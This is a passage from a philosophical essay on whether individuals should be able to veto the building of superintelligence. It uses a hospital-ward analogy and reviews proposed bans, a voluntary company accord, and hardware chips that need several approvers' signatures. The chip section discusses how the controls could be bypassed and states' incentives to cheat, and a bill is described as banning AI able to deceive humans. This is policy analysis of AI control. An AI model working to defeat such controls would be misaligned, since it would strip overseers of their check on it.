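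There are at least two possible defaults for superintelligence. No superintelligence exists, so the default could be that nobody builds one until everyone agrees. But companies are already trying to build it, so the default could also be that they continue until everyone agrees to stop them. Under that second default, a unanimity rule would protect the companies, since any supporter of AI could veto a ban. Rae's criticism would then help the opponents of AI, because they would be the ones the status quo harms.

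One defense of Buchanan comes from the economist Peter Boettke, who wrote in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) that Buchanan gave the status quo no moral weight and treated it only as the place where any reform has to start. This clears Buchanan of complacency, but it does not help Maria, who dies if the ward stays as it is.

Buchanan and Tullock thought people could unanimously agree in advance to decide particular cases without unanimity, as long as nobody yet knew which side they would be on. Before the diagnoses, each patient had a 20 per cent chance of being one of the two who would die without the operation. Operating would have cut the risk of death to 10 per cent, so they could all have agreed to it. But Tom now has his diagnosis, and many of the people who would gain or lose from a delay to superintelligence also know which side they are on.

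Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take the criticism seriously but argue that the critics face an equally hard task. Anyone who calls the status quo illegitimate needs a standard for judging it other than what people agree to, and Buchanan doubted that one exists.

Unanimity may not even achieve what its supporters want. They value it because it approves only changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Dougherty and Edward (2005), in *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, compared voting rules in a model where people's preferences lie along a line. When proposals came up at random, majority rule was almost always better at reaching outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

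Defenders of Tom's veto still have to answer Munger and Vanberg's challenge in the ward case. If consent cannot determine the default, something else must, and the defenders have four main suggestions.

### Killing Tom or letting Maria die

Tom's most obvious argument is the same one the herder makes, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If the operation fails, the surgeon will have killed a man who would otherwise have lived for decades, whereas if the surgeon waits, it is the illness that kills Maria.

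Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, deny that this distinction matters in itself. Operating carries a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths, or one death on average, while waiting leads to two, so they would operate at this risk and at any other below 20 per cent. But they do not give Maria a veto either, since at a risk of 30 per cent they would let her die however strongly she objected.

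Supporters of AI can also accept the distinction and argue that a ban does harm rather than merely allowing it. A surgeon who decides not to operate only lets Maria die, but a hospital that locks the operating theatre to keep out a willing surgeon harms her. A ban on superintelligence would likewise require governments to threaten people with fines or prison for trying to build something that might save her life.

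Coercion needs a justification, but sometimes it has one. Governments used coercion in the COVID-19 lockdowns, which proponents defended by pointing to the illness and deaths that lockdowns prevented (John and Curran 2021). If the police stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd and the patient inside dies, they have not wronged her, because the driver had no right to take that route. Likewise, if Tom has a right against the operation, locking the theatre protects that right, but if he has no such right, locking it wrongs Maria.

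The locked door example helps show that Maria can more plausibly claim that nobody may stop a willing surgeon from helping her than that she can veto waiting. If she could veto waiting, a surgeon who lost his nerve would have to operate anyway. Likewise, if a dying patient could veto the decision not to build superintelligence, the engineers at AI companies would wrong her by all resigning, and hardly anyone believes that. Maria's protection against interference is weaker than Tom's veto would be, because it does not entitle her to anybody's work.

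### How much more does a right weigh?

Tom can argue that he has a right that others not endanger him, while Maria has only a claim that others help her. Steigleder's theory gives this some support, since in it rights primarily require people to avoid certain actions, though they also require people to help each other under some conditions. Steigleder also gives more important rights priority over less important ones, but that does not settle the matter on the ward, because Maria and Tom each have a life at stake.

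Steigleder also thinks nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. But the surgeon would not be sacrificing Tom in the usual sense, because he hopes Tom will survive, and Tom's death would not help Maria.

So Tom needs to say how much more his right weighs than her claim. Let x be the chance that the operation kills everyone, and suppose that endangering a person is k times as serious as failing to save one. Tom would lose 40 years with probability x, and Maria would gain 40 years with probability 1 − x. Her claim is stronger when

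1 − x > kx

or, put another way, when x is less than 1/(1 + k).

If endangering and failing to save are equally serious, k is 1 and the surgeon may operate at any risk below 50 per cent. If k is 9, the limit is 10 per cent, so Tom can stop the operation on the ward only if k is more than 9. He can stop an operation with a 1 per cent risk only if k is more than 99. Someone who thinks k is about 20 should side with Tom when the risk is 10 per cent and with Maria when it is 1 per cent.

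Tom could avoid this result by making k infinite, so that no rescue ever justified endangering anybody. But then an ambulance could never leave the hospital, because it might hit a pedestrian. With any finite k, his right gives him strong protection against large risks but little against small ones, so it is weaker than a veto, which would block both.

### Whose options does waiting keep open?

Another reason to make waiting the default is that people can change their minds later. If the surgeon waits a month, he can still operate, perhaps more safely, but if he operates and fails, everyone on the ward dies and no one there can choose again. Opponents of superintelligence often make this argument, since humanity could refuse to build it in 2026 and still build it in 2060, but could not return from extinction.

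A delay keeps humanity's options open, but for Maria it is as irreversible as a failed operation. Suppose that two more of the ward's ten patients become as ill as Maria every month. The ward could keep its options open for five months, but by then all ten patients would be dead. Humanity would not die out this way, because children are born, but the people who died waiting would never get to use the option.

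The argument is therefore strongest for short delays. Fewer than 1 per cent of people die in a year, so almost everyone would still have the choice after a one-year delay. Almost nobody now alive would still have it after a century. Tom could still say that the survival of humanity matters more than this, but then, like Jonas, he would be relying on a value that everyone shares, and his own refusal would add nothing to it.

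Waiting may also be dangerous for Tom himself. Suppose all ten patients live below a faulty dam that has a 1 per cent chance each year of bursting and killing everyone in the town. Maria is the only engineer who can repair it. If she dies, Tom has a 33 per cent chance of drowning within 40 years, and his life expectancy falls to about 33 years. With the operation, it is 36 years, even allowing for the 10 per cent chance that the operation kills him.

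Supporters of AI make this kind of argument when they say that superintelligence could protect people from pandemics or nuclear war. This answers Tom better than Maria's illness does, because it appeals to his own interests. But he can ask whether the town has looked for another engineer. Governments can reduce the danger of pandemics with vaccines and better ventilation, and they can negotiate over nuclear weapons without a superintelligence. AI might also make some of these dangers worse, as if Maria were as likely to damage the dam as to repair it.

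### Consent for oneself and for other people

Maria can accept a 10 per cent chance of death for herself but not for Tom. On this view their vetoes do not really conflict, because Tom is only refusing to let the surgeon endanger him, while Maria is trying to decide for both of them.

Maria can reply that Tom is also deciding for her, since she will die if he gets his way. But refusing to take part in someone's rescue is different from deciding for her. If Maria needed Tom's bone marrow and he refused, she might die as a result, and many people would think badly of him. Few would say that he had consented to her death on her behalf, or that the surgeon could take the marrow by force.

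The comparison is imperfect because a donor has something the patient needs, whereas Maria needs nothing from Tom and would happily have the operation without him. Steigleder acknowledges that people who face a risk often help to create it by being where they are, but he points out that they are often fully entitled to be there. Tom did not choose to share a machine with Maria, just as people did not choose to share a planet with AI companies, so he keeps his right to refuse even though he is in the way.

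Of the four suggestions, this one comes closest to giving Tom a real veto, because it does not depend on the size of the risk. Its disadvantage, as with vetoes generally, is that Tom's refusal would have the same force even if the other nine patients all wanted the operation and the risk were one in a million. Most people would then think Maria's life mattered more than his consent. The right to decide about one's own body is very strong when other people want to use that body, but weaker when they would only expose it to a slight danger, as every driver does.

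### Testing for a bias towards the status quo

Waiting might look like the natural default only because people are used to a world without superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one study, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60 per cent preferred the service they had, as did 58 per cent of the second, and fewer than 6 per cent of either group preferred the other's service.

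Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. People who think that both increasing and reducing some quantity would be bad need to explain why the present level happens to be best. If they can't, they are probably attached to it only because it is familiar.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent, but they also apply the test to length of life. In a report on biotechnology, the American President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people who lived them, but said it would not want to make lives shorter. Bostrom and Ord think the council should therefore have argued that the present maximum lifespan is the right one. The test supports Maria here, because someone who dismisses deaths from old age as natural, but would be horrified if people started dying at 50, has not explained why today's lifespan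 is the right one.

If the test is applied to the speed of AI development, opponents of superintelligence pass easily, because they think faster development would be worse and slower development would be better. People who oppose both a slowdown and a speed-up need to explain why the current pace is best, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if competition between a few companies had produced exactly the right one.

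Some people might object that changing course is itself disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord answer this with a second version of the test. Suppose that a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe treatment would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

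This version works poorly for a gamble. If the operation on the ward succeeded, nobody would want to give Maria her illness back, but the 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would already have passed. People would be judging only whether success is good, which Tom never denied. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that their treatment is medically safe.

They also accept that leaving things alone can be prudent when the possible losses far exceed the possible gains, and that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Superintelligence would be a very large change. Above all, they ask which consequences would be best and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. Tom may have a right to refuse even if refusing leads to a worse result.

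Bostrom and Ord cite research suggesting that people prefer a harm from inaction to a smaller harm from action, even where no moral rule seems to be involved. If this bias explains part of the feeling that killing is worse than letting die, people should be wary of setting k as high as their first reaction suggests.

### Comparing the strongest complaints

Contractualism does not give each person a veto, at least in the best-known version, developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which counts only reasonable objections. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Objections must also come from typical positions, such as being terminally ill, so a single person with unusual fears cannot block a principle. When Maria and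 Tom both object, a contractualist asks whose complaint is stronger.

The answer can depend on whether we judge the complaints before or after the outcome. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argues for judging them before. His main example, as Rüger (2018) describes it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

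If complaints are judged after the outcome is known, a child who died has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the doctors should choose the first vaccine. But the second vaccine gives every child better prospects beforehand. If life with a paralysed leg is four fifths as good as life in full health, the first vaccine is worth 8 out of 10 to each child and the second is worth 9.99. Doctors who chose the second could truthfully tell every family that they had done what was best for their child. Scanlon originally judged complaints afterwards, but Rüger reports that Scanlon changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article.

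The surgeon could not tell Tom that the operation was best for him. Frick calls such conflicts "competitive at the ex ante stage", meaning that people's interests are opposed even before anyone knows the outcome. The surgeon then has to compare Tom's complaint, a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 years, with Maria's, which is missing out on a 90 per cent chance of gaining 40 years. On average, Tom would lose four years and Maria would miss out on 36, so judged beforehand, her complaint is nine times as strong as his.

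Contractualists who judge complaints as they would stand afterwards look at the harms they can already expect, without waiting to see what happens. Their approach may therefore not help Tom, even though he would by then have lost all 40 years. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance of being badly injured by falling debris. About ten of them will be injured, so somebody will almost certainly have a complaint much stronger than any passenger's wish to travel, which makes air travel wrong on the simplest version of this approach.

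Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Maria's death passes this test if the surgeon waits. Tom's death does not pass if the surgeon operates, because either everyone dies or nobody does, with a 90 per cent chance that nobody does. Endörfer allows that harms that fail this test may be discounted for being unlikely. So Maria's complaint can outweigh Tom's even on the approach that would rule out all commercial flights.

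This result is strange because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would cause 800 million deaths on average, yet it might pass a test that ten injuries from falling debris would fail, only because the deaths would all happen together. Contractualists could avoid this by assessing a general principle instead of a single operation. If surgeons could operate in this way on 100 such wards, the patients in at least one ward would almost certainly die. Somebody in Tom's position would then have a full complaint, equal to Maria's. This reasoning works well for routine activities such as flying, which are Endörfer's main interest, but extinction can happen only once, so nobody can expect a steady number of failures.

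Contractualism refuses to add up complaints, which seems to protect the individual against the crowd, but it also ignores how many people are in Tom's position. If 8,000 healthy patients shared the machine with Maria, the operation would kill about 800 people on average to save two, but no healthy patient's complaint would be stronger than Tom's. There is always a child somewhere who will die this month without a cure. If contractualists compared only the years that individuals stand to gain or lose, her complaint could justify exposing eight billion people to almost any risk below 50 per cent by launching superintelligence.

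John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks that judging complaints before the outcome is known fits people's intuitions in many cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualism cannot treat risks alike just because they have the same expected loss. The legal scholar Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

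Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victims are. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill one of them or leave the other 25 with minor disfigurements. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the fatal box, you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in that box, so on Frick's view it is better for everyone beforehand if you let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see into the boxes should make a difference.

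The ward has the same problem. Suppose the hospital knows that two of the ten patients are dying but has lost the list of their names. Each patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying if the surgeon waits and a 30 per cent chance if he operates, so waiting is better for all of them. Then a nurse finds the list, and Maria is on it. If the surgeon waits, she loses a 70 per cent chance of another 40 years. If he operates, Tom faces a 30 per cent chance of losing his. Her complaint is stronger, so the surgeon should operate. For superintelligence, this would mean that better medical diagnosis could turn a good reason to wait into a good reason to launch, even though nobody's health had changed.

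Tom's best reply within contractualism is that he is complaining about more than lost years. Endörfer cites Rahul Kumar's point that people can object to a kind of conduct in itself, apart from its effects on them. Tom could object to being someone others may gamble with once they find a person who needs the gamble more. If this objection makes his complaint more than nine times as strong, he wins the ward case. That again depends on the value of k, which contractualism does not specify.

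### Which symmetries survive

Supporters of AI are right that refusal alone cannot decide the matter, because each option has someone who refuses it. They are also right that Maria loses as much by dying as Tom would, and that a delay she does not survive is irreversible for her. If an argument for a veto ignored her, or treated her death as just the way things are, it would deserve Rae's criticism.

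Her veto would not necessarily be as strong as his. People can respect Tom's refusal by leaving him alone, while a veto over waiting would oblige somebody to build the machine. She can also consent to the danger only on her own behalf, but it would fall on him too. These differences justify making waiting the default when the risk is large, but they do not make Tom's refusal absolute. Once the operation is safe enough, he can no longer reasonably ask her to die for his safety.

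Until then, the people who keep Maria waiting owe her help as well as an explanation. The hospital should look for a treatment she can have alone, pay for it generously and keep trying to make the shared operation safer. If it only blocked the operation, Maria would have a serious complaint against it, even though Tom would still have his right not to be endangered.

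## Proposed bans and shared controls on AI compared with a veto

Tom, on the hospital ward, claimed the power to stop the operation by himself for as long as he liked. None of the leading proposals for controlling superintelligence would give every person that power, but most would let somebody refuse on the public's behalf. How close each comes to an individual veto depends on who may refuse, whether one refusal is enough, what happens by default and what would lift the refusal.

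### A prohibition until two conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

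If scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it, the prohibition would stay. The public would not have to prove the scientists wrong, just as a patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. The institute worries about lost jobs, freedom and dignity as well as extinction.

A single member of the public would have no such power. The statement does not define strong support, but if it meant two thirds of the world's 8.2 billion people, opponents would need about 2.7 billion refusals to keep the prohibition in place. This would stop any one person from holding out for money, but it would also leave her unable to protect herself against a large majority. The statement also does not specify which countries' publics count, so a company could claim buy-in after a favourable poll of Americans that left out the labourer in Niger.

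*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. This suggests that developers lack strong public support today, but not that most people would refuse for ever, since anyone who agrees with the statement accepts that superintelligence could go ahead once both conditions were met.

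Scientists may never agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built it. If Bostrom is right that safety research will speed up once a superintelligence exists, the prohibition would block much of the research that could end it. The Future of Life Institute replies in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could still help solve humanity's most pressing problems without superintelligence. Drugs discovered with such tools might save Maria, but they would do little to show that superintelligence was safe. Supporters of the statement therefore have to accept that the prohibition could last a very long time.

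### A ban in one country

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put a ban into American law. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies had endorsed it.

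The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

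The permanent ban is in one way stricter than a veto. Tom could change his mind and let the surgeon operate, but under the bill no American company could build superintelligence unless Congress changed the law, even if all eight billion people agreed. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence was similar. For other advanced AI, the department could approve or refuse a system on everyone's behalf, and a citizen who thought the risk too high could not stop an approved system.

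The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. It lists six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits. The ban covers use inside a company, so it could apply to models that developers never release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

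In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, even if they had harmed no one. He adds that it would outlaw today's leading models, since its sponsors say current AI can automate research to build smarter AI.

Waiting for harm before acting would make no sense when the harm is extinction. Imposing a risk can also be wrong when no harm follows: a man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour has done wrong even if the gun does not fire. Schlangen's complaint about today's models is more serious, because the argument for a veto over superintelligence assumes that everyone else could carry on as before. A ban that took away the AI people already use would undermine that argument.

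Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing them. That would help only if developers could remove them without ruining the model.

Other critics, some of them in the industry, object to an American pause without an international agreement. A pause could backfire if developers elsewhere carried on. The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the American pause would not depend on one. Casar also argues that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address the fear that China would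 continue.

In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. According to Reason, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar wants the narrower ban to last until people have better control of the situation. That would make it more similar to a weaker veto than the permanent ban is, although Congress would still hold the power.

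### A promise from six companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

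The accord gives the people at risk no power to refuse, and companies carry on unless they themselves decide to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is nevertheless "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An individual veto would be too, but it would matter who could waive it. Someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. If the companies made their promise to the president, he could release them without asking anyone whose life was in danger. They may instead have made it to the public, but nobody has said who may complain if a company breaks it.

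Supporters of the accord can reply that companies can act on a voluntary promise immediately, while the Sanders and Casar bill may never pass, and that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Trump also describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and many people who share that view would think a binding pause would help China.

The promised independent audits could still be useful, because good auditors could see more than METR's reviewers did when they assessed Anthropic's risk from the company's own report. But an alarming audit protects people only if somebody acts on it, and the accord leaves that to the companies.

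### Chips that need several signatures

A ban does little if a company or country can ignore it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss building the rules into computer chips. Each advanced AI chip would have a second processor, protected against tampering, that checked whether a task obeyed agreed rules. It might, for example, block the training of a very large model that had not passed safety tests.

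The chip would accept new rules only if the parties in charge had approved them with cryptographic signatures, digital seals that are very hard to forge. Aarne and Petrie call these parties "approvers" and expect them to be major states or groups of states.

In a k of n system there are n votes, and a change needs at least k of them. Opponents can block it once fewer than k possible supporters remain, which takes n − k + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, but that many refusals would still leave k supporters.) With five votes, the numbers are:

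| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

Each of the five parties has a veto only if all five must sign. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires all five signatures for any change to the rules, because a major power would probably not accept rules that the others could impose on it.

But a veto over changes to the rules does not give each approver a veto over AI. If the chips currently allow dangerous training and four of the five approvers want to forbid it, the fifth can keep it permitted by refusing to sign. The rules would then stay as permissive as the most risk-tolerant approver wanted.

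An expiry date can reverse this default. Suppose each set of rules lasts three months, after which the chips lock unless the approvers renew it. If renewal needs all five signatures, any approver can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If it needs only three, the chips lock only if at least three approvers refuse.

If a single approver could shut down every chip by withholding its signature, it could demand concessions for signing. An approver that had secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips could also disable everyone else's. The basic design therefore lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, renew the existing rules.

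Aarne and Petrie also consider that the veto might be desirable. It would ensure that "AI development can only occur with the consent of all major stakeholders", which might be justified for a technology that could threaten humanity's existence. They think this would be most practical if the veto covered only chips used for research. One refusal could then stop new training while a hospital kept using the AI it already had, which would avoid much of the usual stalemate. They also see some value in the bargaining, since countries that had fallen behind could use their veto to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

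Countries might also join such an agreement and then cheat. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival powers. The agreement is worth 1 to each of them and winning a race to build advanced AI is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Let d be the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first power to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating does not pay as long as

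W × (1 − d) × q < 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a power should keep to the agreement unless cheating would give it a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. If W is 2, that threshold drops to 56 per cent, so even a modest head start could tempt an ambitious government to cheat. The model also gives defeat by a rival the same value as extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat to extinction, which makes cheating more attractive than the model implies.

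Even if the chips worked perfectly, only governments would hold the vetoes, much as Australia claimed the right to refuse French fallout on behalf of Australians. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. The labourer in Niger might then have a small share in that group's veto, but her government could approve against her wishes.

### A claim that one person could bring

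Human rights law may offer more to someone whose government ignores her. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It says that governments should not put off preventing serious and irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Under this argument, a state would have to act against a risk of extinction before anyone had established how large it was.

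Someone relying on this duty could complain that her government had failed to protect her life. Her claim would be against the state, not the AI company, and she could ask for regulation, such as mandatory safety tests for developers. She could not win just by refusing to accept the risk. The German woman who complained about the Large Hadron Collider made a similar claim, and the judges asked whether the government had weighed the evidence responsibly, not whether she accepted the danger.

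She might also have nowhere to take her complaint. The UN Human Rights Committee hears individuals' complaints only against countries that have accepted the procedure, which the United States has not. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from four Swiss women about their government's climate policy because none had shown that she was affected severely enough. But it heard their association's case and ruled against Switzerland. An association might also be the best hope for people who fear extinction, because when everyone shares a risk equally, each person has Pauling's problem of showing a special injury.

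Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. If it required states to prevent every catastrophe that nobody had ruled out, no state could comply. The right to life also protects Maria. If a government banned the only machine that could save her, she could say it had failed to protect her life.

They answer that uncertainty does not excuse doing nothing when the possible harm is so large and irreversible. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not entitle anyone to a complete ban, because a state might fulfil its duty by holding developers to a strict safety standard.

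### Who could still say no?

| Proposal | Who may refuse | Is one refusal enough? | Default | What would lift the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual veto | Everyone at risk | Yes | No superintelligence | The agreement of whoever refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, as groups | No | No superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
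| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, and a department for other advanced AI | Not a citizen's | No superintelligence | A change in the law, or the department's approval for other advanced AI |
| White House Accord | Each company, for its own work | Not for the whole industry | Development continues | The company's own decision |
| Chips with several approvers | Major states or groups of states | Only if every signature is needed | Depends on what happens when the rules expire | The missing signatures |
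| Right to life | A court, after a complaint | One complaint can start a case | Development continues until the state acts | Adequate regulation |

The Statement and the Act keep the default that Tom wanted, and the Statement also lets the public refuse without giving scientific reasons. Neither lets one person stop everyone else, a power Häggström rejected because it leads to stalemate. The chips can keep that power but give it to governments, so they protect a citizen only when her government shares her view. Under the right to life, the claim still belongs to the individual, as Hansson's demand for a justification did, but a judge decides whether the justification is good enough. The accord keeps only the idea that a commitment can be morally binding without a court, and the companies made themselves the ones who may refuse.

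Some of these proposals would come closer to an individual veto if they were combined. Suppose that training a more powerful model required every approver's signature, and that the right to life obliged each government to see good evidence of safety before it signed. One person could then challenge her own government's signature in court, and if she won, training would stop everywhere until the evidence improved. The same arrangement would also let one badly informed court stop training worldwide.
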